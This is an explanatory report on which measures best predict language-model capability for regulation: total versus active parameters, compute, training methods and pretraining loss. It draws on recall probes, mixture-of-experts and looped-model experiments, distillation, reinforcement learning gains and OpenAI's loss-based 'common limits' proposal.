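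Bojie Li's study tests whether the relationship between parameter count and knowledge holds in released models. Its aim was to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from what they can recall, which required first fitting a relationship on models of known size.

Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 asked for a computer scientist's field and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors. The remaining 97 were mostly written by hand. One question in the easiest tier asks for the capital of Norway, one in the fifth asks for the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and one in the seventh asks which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. Li sorted the questions into tiers using six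 "landmark" models of increasing ability. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not.

After removing 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, Li gave each model the average of its seven tier scores, with no deduction for wrong answers. Across 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the fitted line was:

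Score = 24.2% + 15.9 points × log₁₀(total parameters in billions)

This gives a score of about 24% for a model with a billion parameters, 56% at 100 billion and 72% at a trillion. Model size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). That figure is high partly because the largest model has almost 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and even a loose relationship looks strong across such a wide range.

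The number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its parameter count, but these scores grow with the logarithm of that count. Li's explanation is that a few facts appear on the web very often and a great many appear rarely. A model ten times as large can store roughly ten times as many facts, but most of the additional ones are rarer. Each further step toward obscure facts therefore requires multiplying the model's size again.

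A score gives only a rough estimate of a single model's size. When Li left each model out in turn and estimated its size from its score, 72% of the estimates fell within a factor of two of the true size and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends 3.2-fold in each direction, so for an estimate of 300 billion parameters it runs from about 94 billion to 960 billion.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis from an earlier version of the paper and found two serious faults. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The code also rounded negative tier scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, which raised the scores of small models that guessed a lot. Correcting both faults cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.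 Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without outside review, and that "no single point estimate is honest". The current version scores wrong answers as zero instead of penalizing them, which makes the rounding irrelevant, and estimates GPT-5.5 at between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters. The sizes of closed models remain guesswork, but the trend across models of known size doesn't depend on those estimates.

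### Total or active parameters

For the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the sample, total parameters predicted recall scores better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41). These models also scored 2 to 4 points higher than dense models with the same total, so their recall is close to that of dense models of their full size. This agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found in small models.

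The gap between 0.67 and 0.41 is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers who build larger models tend to raise both counts, so the R² for each partly reflects the effect of the other. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the active counts in this sample mostly lie between 10 and 40 billion, and a predictor that barely varies will usually have a low R² even if it matters. They prefer to compare how accurately one can infer each count from a model's score. In the earlier version, the typical error was 1.49-fold for total parameters and 1.69-fold for active ones, which is a much smaller gap. But the narrow range makes this comparison too favorable to active parameters, because guessing 20 billion for every model in that band would never be wrong by more than a factor of two, even without looking at the scores.

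The choice of questions may also favor total parameters. Li ordered the landmark models by total size and dropped questions that a smaller one answered and a larger one missed, about 15% of the candidates. Qwen 3 235B, which uses 22 billion parameters per token, ranks above the dense Qwen 3 32B, which uses all 32 billion, so any question that Qwen 3 32B answered and Qwen 3 235B missed was dropped. Li found that leaving landmarks out of the fit barely changes it, but that check doesn't change which questions were included.

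Differences in training data and post-training cause much of the remaining scatter. Model size and data quality may also be correlated, because a company that can afford a very large model may also have better training text. Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron scored like a model seven times its size, while Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored like a model with 18 billion. Li attributes Nemotron's result to heavy post-training and suspects that Llama 4 Scout refuses to answer when unsure.

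Refusals can lower a score a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. On the fifth tier, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one declined 85%. Li counts a refusal as ignorance, but the newer model may still hold the facts. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge if that model often refuses.

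### Newer models of the same size

Li also tested whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to +0.33). The "Densing Law", the claim that capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months, predicts a rise about ten times as large. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn Li's result on the earlier data, for instance by controlling for developer and model family, but it held each time.

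The interval is still consistent with modest progress. At its upper end, scores would rise by about 4 points per year, which equals the gain from making a model 1.8 times as large.

Li compared the questions with four standard tests, using scores that developers had published. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Test | Models | R² with total parameters | R² of Li's questions, same models | Change per month at fixed size |
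|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | +1.99 points |

Size predicts scores less well on tests that depend more on reasoning, and models of a given size improve faster on those tests. SimpleQA is the most useful comparison because Li did not help choose its questions, though ten models is a small sample.

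Li never tested training compute as a predictor, which leaves a gap in the case for parameters, but the flat time trend offers an indirect clue. Some recent small models were trained on enormous amounts of text, such as the 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's list, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If newer models of a given size have generally had more training compute as well, the extra compute has barely improved their recall of rare facts. Li's comparison of 30 models with and without a "thinking" mode suggests that inference compute also helps little. Thinking raised scores by 2.3 points on average, with the largest gains on medium-hard questions and none on the hardest tier. It may help a model retrieve stored facts, but it can't supply missing ones.

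Li cites a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues that found an R² of 0.98 between size and accuracy on rare facts within the BLOOM family. Studying a single family removed differences in training data but not in compute. The BLOOM models are dense and were trained on nearly the same amount of text, so their training compute rose with their parameter count.

### Professional knowledge and specialist models

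*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) provides a partly independent check with questions closer to practical use. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, engineering and software, and models must answer without search tools. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. General ability did not reliably predict knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion total parameters, did well on an index of general ability, but its accuracy on these questions was close to the 16% of Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models. This single case fits the view that recall depends on total size while reasoning does not. Artificial Analysis (2025), the firm that runs the test, also plots accuracy against total parameters for open-weight models, but such a plot cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of training data and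 compute.

Whether a model recalls a fact depends on how often the fact appears in the training text as well as on the model's size. Li found that models recalled the names of prominent places and institutions 73% of the time but their founding years only 47% of the time, probably because far more pages mention the name than the year. Founding years were easier to recall for journals than the journals' prominence would suggest, and much harder for towns. If the same pattern holds for technical facts, a small model may hold a dangerous fact that is repeated on hundreds of pages, while only a very large one would hold a detail from a few obscure papers.

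This pattern applies to models trained on a broad sample of the web. Someone who wanted a model to know one subject could repeat the relevant text many times during training, and the capacity experiments suggest that a small model would then be enough. At 2 bits per parameter, a million facts of 50 bits each would fit in 25 million parameters. The model would need more parameters to use language well, but still far fewer than a general model that picked up the same facts by chance. A ranking by total parameters would place this specialist model near the bottom.

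## What separates reasoning from memory when models are scaled

If stored facts follow total parameters, the second view still has to explain reasoning. Its answer is that reasoning follows the computation a model spends on each answer. A developer can increase that computation by using more parameters for each token, or by passing each token through the same layers several times. A user can increase it by letting the model write more before it answers. All of these fit into a slightly longer version of the formula for inference compute:

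Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × passes through the layers × tokens processed

Researchers have varied these quantities one at a time, mostly in small models. They usually count a task as memory if the model has to supply facts that aren't in the question, and as reasoning if it has to work out the answer from information in the question. The experiments used trivia, school mathematics, short programs and artificial puzzles, which are at best stand-ins for dangerous capabilities.

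### Why extra experts mostly add memory

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) argues that adding experts to a model improves its memory much more than its reasoning. The paper begins with a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Given a list of the lines, the model has to determine whether a path of exactly two lines connects two given points.

In a model with one layer, attention gathers information from the whole list into a single vector, which an expert then processes. The length of the vector is the model's width. Solving the puzzle means comparing all the points joined to the start with all the points joined to the finish, and a narrow vector can't hold enough information to do this. Adding experts doesn't help, because each one receives only that vector. Jelassi and colleagues proved that the necessary width grows almost in proportion to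 the number of points, however many experts the model has. A dense model whose width equals the number of points can solve the puzzle.

The number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of the layer's width. A model with *K* experts is therefore narrower by a factor of √*K* than a dense model with the same total parameters. With 64 experts, it has an eighth of the width. Beyond a certain number of experts, it is too narrow to solve puzzles that the dense model can solve.

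In theory, a mixture-of-experts model can memorize with fewer active parameters than a dense model. Suppose a model has to memorize arbitrary yes-or-no labels for *n* random inputs, each a sequence of vectors of width *m*. A dense model needs roughly *n* parameters and uses all of them on every input. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router can divide the inputs among *K* experts, so that each expert memorizes only about *n*/*K* of them. With the best number of experts, √(*n*/*m*), the model needs only about √(*nm*) active parameters. For a million inputs of width 100, that means 100 experts and about 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

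The proof about graphs covers a one-layer model that answers in one pass. A model with many layers, or one that writes out intermediate results, can handle the comparison in stages. The theorem therefore doesn't set a limit for real models, but it explains why one might expect experts to help with some tasks and not others.

Jelassi and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in trained models with 12 layers. To test memory, they trained models on invented phone books and recorded the largest book that each could recall with at least 90% accuracy. Capacity rose with total parameters, even when the router picked only 2 of 64 experts. One model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. To test reasoning, they trained models on a million graphs and tested whether they could find the shortest path through new graphs of 50 points. Accuracy rose with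 active parameters, and extra experts made little difference. However, the number of layers and the number of experts per token were fixed, so active parameters could grow only through greater width. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of width from that of additional computation.

Larger models, trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics, gave similar results. Mixture-of-experts models matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on five tests of world knowledge, but did worse on tests of common sense and mathematics. This comparison is demanding for mixture-of-experts models, because a dense model of the same total size does much more computation per token. When Jelassi and colleagues instead compared models with equal perplexity, the mixture-of-experts models did better on knowledge and about as well on reasoning.

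### When more experts make mathematics worse

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that extra experts can reduce mathematical ability. They trained families of 16-layer models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of which were mathematics. They varied the width, the number of experts in each layer (from 8 to 256) and the number of experts that process each token (from 2 to 16).

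Pretraining loss fell steadily as the number of experts rose. Scores on TriviaQA, a trivia test, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, improved as loss fell. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, accuracy rose at first and then declined while loss kept falling.

Two quantities accounted for the difference. One was active compute. Among models with the same loss, those that used more experts per token did better at mathematics. The other was the number of training tokens per total parameter. Mathematical accuracy peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter, which for 125 billion tokens means a model with roughly 6 billion total parameters, while recall kept improving in models well above that size. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that adding experts divides the same text among more of them, so each gets too little training to learn a general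 method.

The peak may not matter much for today's largest models. Kimi K2 had about 15 training tokens per total parameter, only slightly past the best ratio if that ratio, found in models hundreds of times smaller, holds at its size. Nakamura and colleagues also say that more training text could favor sparser models even for reasoning. In their experiments, extra experts helped with everything when active parameters were few, and denser models did better at mathematics only at larger active sizes.

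Liew and colleagues found that total parameters predict pretraining loss much better than active parameters do. In their fitted equation, doubling total parameters lowers loss by about 3.5%, while halving the number of experts used per token raises it by only about 1.3%. A developer who looked only at loss would keep adding experts, but some of the models in the GSM8K experiment got worse at mathematics as their loss improved. The case for training compute relies on loss predicting capability, and for mathematics, whether it does appears to depend on the model's design.

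The evidence is not entirely consistent. Jelassi and colleagues found no reasoning advantage for dense models at equal perplexity, whereas Nakamura and colleagues found an advantage for models with more active compute at equal loss. Jelassi and colleagues also classify HellaSwag as a reasoning test, while Nakamura and colleagues classify it as a memory test, which suggests that the boundary between the two skills is partly a matter of judgment.

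### A comparison between phone-sized models

*MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes mixture-of-experts models that Meta built to run on phones. The largest has 5.3 billion parameters and uses 0.9 billion of them per token. The paper compares it with several dense models, including Qwen3.5 2B, which uses all of its 1.9 billion parameters for each token.

| Test | MobileMoE-L | Qwen3.5 2B |
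|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 58.1% | 32.6% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 26.7% | 10.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 37.8% | 48.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.7% | 65.3% |

The model with more total parameters was ahead on facts, and the model with more active parameters was ahead on reasoning. This fits the second view, but different companies trained the two models on different data. The mathematics result also reversed after both models underwent instruction tuning, a form of post-training, with MobileMoE-L scoring 77.6% on GSM8K and Qwen3.5 2B scoring 61.3%. Tuning didn't change the number of active parameters, so the original gap can't have come from active parameters alone. Qwen3.5 2B kept a smaller lead on BIG-Bench Hard.

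Chen and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they changed only the number of experts and measured loss rather than separate skills. Loss fell as the number rose from one to eight and fell little after that.

### Larger models or more text

The experiments with mixture-of-experts models kept the amount of training text fixed. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) instead kept training compute fixed and asked how a developer should divide it between parameters and text. They used dense models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters and nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving smaller models more text. They then fitted a curve relating model size to loss on the correct answers to a test, and took the curve's lowest point as the best size for the skill tested.

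The best model size was larger for factual questions than for predicting text in general, and smaller for code. This held on both the datasets used to form the hypothesis and others set aside to check it.

The training text contained about three times as many knowledge-rich documents as code, which was another possible explanation. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the share of code from about 11% to over 80%, and the share of knowledge-rich documents from 22% to 85%. The best model size for each skill grew with its share of the text, but at equal shares the best model for knowledge was still larger than the best model for code. Their explanation is that code follows rules and so is easier to compress, whereas most facts have to be stored one by one. They ran this check only at the smallest compute budget, about a six-millionth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B.

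This study supports a difference between knowledge and reasoning, but not the claim that reasoning simply depends on computation per answer. In a dense model, fewer parameters means less computation per token. Code tasks did best with smaller models than knowledge tasks did, so they needed more training text. The best ratio of tokens to parameters for GSM8K suggests much the same. Reasoning seems to need both enough computation per token and enough training per parameter, and the active parameter count measures only the first.

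Performance on code is also an imperfect measure of reasoning, as Roberts and colleagues acknowledge. They measured how well models predicted correct programs, which is easier than writing a program that runs.

### Using the same weights again

Looped models provide a cleaner test because they add computation without adding weights. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared each looped model with two ordinary ones. One had the same number of parameters but made only a single pass through its layers, and the other used the same amount of computation but had separate weights for every layer.

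On simple puzzles, accuracy depended almost entirely on the amount of computation. A one-layer model trained to add 32 three-digit numbers got none of the sums right. A model that applied one layer 12 times got 99.6% right, and a model with 12 separate layers got 100%. Long addition repeats one operation, so a single set of weights can do all the steps. On small algebra problems, one layer scored 24.5% with one pass, 52.3% with two, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight, the same as a model with eight separate layers.

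Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. Their baseline was a 24-layer model with about a billion parameters. The three 12-layer versions below have about half as many parameters. One runs all its layers once, one runs them all twice, and one runs its middle four layers four times and the rest once. Both looped versions do as much computation as the 24-layer model. The "basic reasoning" tasks include working out a variable from a short list of assignments, such as finding *d* from *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = *a*, *d* = *b*.

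| Test | 12 layers, one pass | 12 layers, two passes | 12 layers, middle repeated | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory | 8.2% | 9.3% | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Questions about a supplied text | 26.9% | 30.8% | 32.3% | 33.9% |
| Math word problems | 26.7% | 34.3% | 28.3% | 29.3% |
| Basic reasoning | 35.7% | 51.2% | 56.5% | 47.5% |

With two full passes, the small model closed about a third of its gap on facts and overtook the 24-layer model on both kinds of reasoning, as the second view predicts. With only the middle layers repeated, it almost caught up on facts but closed less than two-thirds of the gap on math problems. Both versions have the same number of parameters and do the same amount of computation, so neither quantity can explain the difference.

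Repetition also improved recall in the smallest models. A four-layer model answered 1.8% of factual questions correctly with one pass and 6.7% with six. The extra computation may have helped these models learn or retrieve facts that they already had room to store.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* tested looping at a larger scale. Its Ouro models have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, pass each token through those parameters four times, and were trained on up to 7.7 trillion tokens. On most tests they match ordinary models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters respectively. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation per token as one pass through 10.4 billion, so looping saved memory but not computation. In the paper's smaller controlled experiments, looping did not increase how many facts models could store, but it made them much better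 at combining stored facts, for example when they had to look up one fact to find another.

A regulator who knew only Ouro's parameter count would underestimate its computation per token about fourfold. The number of passes can also vary, since the models can learn to stop early on easy tokens and continue on hard ones.

The gains from looping can look large on difficult mathematics. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports that the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model scored 26.7% on a 2026 mathematics competition, while an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters scored 3.3%. Those scores are equivalent to eight and one correct answers out of 30. But the researchers used different reinforcement learning methods for Ouro and the ordinary models, so the gap can't all be attributed to looping.

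Saunshi and colleagues also showed that reasoning can improve with no change in parameters or computation per answer. They trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that made successive blocks of layers resemble one another, as if the model were looped. Perplexity was almost the same as without the penalty (7.38 compared with 7.40), but accuracy on math problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%.

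### Thinking for longer

Most current models get extra computation by writing out intermediate steps, a method called chain-of-thought. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes it as a way to use more computation through additional tokens. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps the model can do before it has to produce a token. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the model can build on it when producing the next token. Saunshi and colleagues compare this to a loop that produces one token per pass, and prove that a looped model could in principle reproduce a chain of *T* steps with *T* loops.

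The formula for inference compute shows roughly how many more tokens a model with fewer active parameters can process with the same computation. Llama 3.1 405B has about 12 times as many active parameters as Kimi K2, so Kimi K2 can process about 12,400 tokens with the computation Llama needs for 1,000. A user can therefore give a model with fewer active parameters as much computation per answer as one with more by letting it write for longer, though equal computation doesn't guarantee equal ability.

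Users can also run a model many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time would solve it at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time. The user still needs a way to recognize the correct answer. Some tasks provide one, such as checking whether a program runs or an attempted intrusion works. Without such a check, users often take the most frequent answer, which helps only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one.

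There are several situations in which more thinking can't replace a larger or better-trained model:

- Thinking can't supply a fact that the model never learned, as Bojie Li's results on the most obscure questions suggest.
- If the chance of success on each attempt is close to zero, even thousands of attempts may fail.
- Returns diminish. In the looped language models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of layers a token passed through, counting repeats, so each further gain of the same size required twice as much computation.
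- Extra attempts don't remove weaknesses from pretraining. Nakamura and colleagues had each model answer every GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. Scores rose, but models with too many experts still did worse than models with fewer. Reinforcement learning on similar problems didn't remove the drop either.

Models can also do some reasoning without writing out any steps. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Two models that write the same number of tokens may therefore do very different amounts of reasoning per token. Pretraining improves with more compute, more parameters and better data, so the finding does not show which of these matters most. It suggests that a measure of reasoning ability has to account for pretraining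 as well as the computation spent on each answer.

### Where memory and reasoning overlap

Many reasoning problems depend on stored knowledge. A mathematician who remembers a useful theorem doesn't have to derive it, and a programmer who remembers how a library works doesn't have to experiment to find out. More memory might therefore improve reasoning directly.

Engram, a memory module from DeepSeek (2026), gives a mixture-of-experts model a large table of stored entries for short sequences of tokens, such as names and common phrases, which the model looks up instead of reconstructing in its layers. DeepSeek reports that the added memory improved results on reasoning tests as well as factual ones. The proposed explanation is that lookup reduces the routine processing in the early layers, which leaves more of the network available for harder problems. If that is right, memory can partly replace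 computation, and a model with many total parameters may reason better than its active parameter count would suggest.

Extra capacity can also do harm, because a model may use it to memorize training examples instead of learning to solve them. Jelassi and colleagues compared accuracy on math problems from the training data with accuracy on new ones. Above about 159 million parameters, the gap was wider for mixture-of-experts models than for dense models.

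Repeated text makes this worse. Jha and colleagues trained dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters and the same total amount of text, but replaced more and more of the text with repeats. Small dense models could be trained on the same text about eight times with little damage, while comparable mixture-of-experts models began to get worse after four. The mixture-of-experts models predicted unseen text better than the dense ones when all the training text was new, but worse by 32 repetitions. The pattern was similar for web pages, code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles.

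Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can prevent some of the damage by making it harder for the network to memorize exact passages. With strong enough dropout, the mixture-of-experts models stayed ahead of dense ones even after 64 repetitions, although no method fully made up for the lack of new text.

Repeated training data may also explain part of the apparent conflict between memory and reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues found that adding experts eventually reduced scores on programming tests as well as on mathematics. They trained their programming models mostly on Python code that they repeated four times, the point at which small mixture-of-experts models began to perform worse in the repetition experiments. Some of the decline in programming may therefore have come from overfitting to repeated code, which more varied training data could have prevented.

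## The case that training methods and data matter more than either measure

The strongest single piece of evidence that training methods and data matter more comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study that related loss to training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were among the most capable models anywhere at the time. Outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years. He also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run passing 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026),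 a Chinese account of his post.

Anthropic gave no totals for individual models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, reports a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replies there that "most" leaves room for the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶, and he guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. If that is right, capability may still follow compute at the very top of the range, though the models just below it needed surprisingly little. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes either, so we can't tell from the disclosure whether parameter count would have been a better predictor.

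### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a saving in compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show a natural way for a company to calculate this saving. The company trains a new model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses the scaling curve for last year's methods to estimate how much compute they would have needed to match the new model's performance. If they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP, the new methods are about three times as efficient.

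Outsiders have to work from published scores. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 per year. Ho and colleagues later used their combined capability number and arrived at about sixfold per year. The difference matters a great deal for a fixed compute threshold:

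| Compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today | At 2.8-fold per year | At sixfold per year |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

These estimates attribute to methods all the improvement that compute doesn't explain. That includes the effect of better training data, and it may include the effect of training aimed at the benchmarks. The estimates also describe general ability, so applying them to a dangerous capability requires assuming that the compute needed for that capability falls at the same rate.

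*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim about parameters. It compares open models with a family of reference models whose scores rise predictably with size. A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, and its density is its effective size divided by its actual size. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2. The highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months, which is roughly an elevenfold increase per year. At that rate, a score that takes 100 billion parameters today would take about 9 billion a year from now.

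Density measures capability per parameter, not per FLOP. Developers can raise it by training a small model on far more text, as many now do, so part of the trend comes from extra compute rather than better methods. The law also fails for the recall of obscure facts, which has barely improved at a given model size. The law is strong evidence against parameter count as a predictor of reasoning, coding and mathematics, but much weaker evidence against training compute.

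### How small models inherit capability

Distillation lets a developer produce a capable model that ranks low on both measures. A small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher can supply a probability for every possible next token, while ordinary text shows only the one that came next, so the student learns more from each passage.

A 2025 article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter gives an early example of training a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, the language model BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Meta trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a much larger model called Behemoth.

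The article distinguishes the compute that trains the teacher, the compute the teacher uses to produce its outputs, and the compute that trains the student. Rules typically count only the last. Suppose a teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and has 100 billion active parameters, while the student is a dense model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

- Training the student takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP.
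- Running the teacher over the same tokens takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP.

The student's own training is about 0.6% of the total. Counting all of the teacher's training compute would also be a problem, because one teacher can train many students, and each would rank as a frontier model however weak.

Synthetic data, or training text written by a model, has a similar effect but is easier to count. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote this text for Microsoft's phi-4, using about a quarter as much compute as the pre-training budget. The European Union's rules count this compute, but President Biden's executive order did not. Neither approach captures everything. Moonshot AI used models to build whole practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and rules for marking the results. Developers also use models to grade and filter training text, and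 train separate reward models to score answers during reinforcement learning. A FLOP count reflects little of the quality of any of this material.

A student model can't store more facts than its parameters have room for, so distillation should transfer skills more completely than rare knowledge. Developers can also keep a model from gaining a capability by filtering hazardous material out of its training data.

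### What post-training adds

Reinforcement learning for reasoning gives the clearest cases of large gains from little compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, using 10% more compute for pre-training would have lowered the loss by about half a percent.

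DeepSeek published more about a second case, its R1-Zero model. The model scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Some of this gain supports the second view, because o1 and R1-Zero also use more inference compute, writing far more before they answer. But a model that hasn't learned to check its steps or drop a failing approach gains less from writing a long answer. The amount of computation per answer therefore matters, but a regulator who knew only that amount wouldn't know how well the model uses it.

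The timing of progress across the industry fits this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures showed a speed-up, apparently driven by reasoning models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looks at companies separately and observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. He suggests that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. That would be good evidence that method matters, since the same change would have had a similar effect at two different times. But others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that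 help with research, and the trends alone can't show which explanation is right.

Developers can also improve a finished model without training it further. Claude Code, for example, connects a Claude model to programming tools and files, which makes the model much better at programming without changing its parameter count or training compute.

### Loss as a rival predictor

If training methods change how much capability a given amount of compute produces, a regulator could try measuring something closer to capability itself. Pretraining loss is the obvious candidate, because more parameters, more training text and better pretraining methods all help to lower it.

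Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made the case in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. Models of all three sizes scored about the same when they had reached the same loss, though the smaller ones had to train for longer to reach it. On some tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The pattern remained under more lenient scoring, so the scoring rule can't fully explain it.

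The models all used the same training text, tokens and basic design, so the finding shows that loss can replace size and compute as a predictor when those are held constant. It doesn't show that two companies' models with equal loss will have equal abilities. The tests again covered ordinary knowledge and mathematics. Nakamura and colleagues have since found mixture-of-experts models that got worse at mathematics as their loss fell.

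The idea became a policy proposal in November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure. He argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a very good compressor of text, and that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. Loss also doesn't saturate as quickly as ordinary test scores, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

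Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until they had reached some specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in which he expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, which makes them easy to convert back to probabilities. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it gave the correct next token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of about 40%. The probability is about 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761, and about 50% for Pachocki's range.

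How soon models might reach Pachocki's range depends on a recent, sharp acceleration in the decline of OpenAI's pretraining loss. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, analysed the data two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, seven times as fast. An unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, a further drop of 0.032 would take about two and a half months, which would bring OpenAI to the edge of Pachocki's range in early 2027. This is a simple extrapolation from a handful of models.

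It isn't clear how much of the bend reflects better methods. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of date, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from compute. OpenAI hasn't published that chart.

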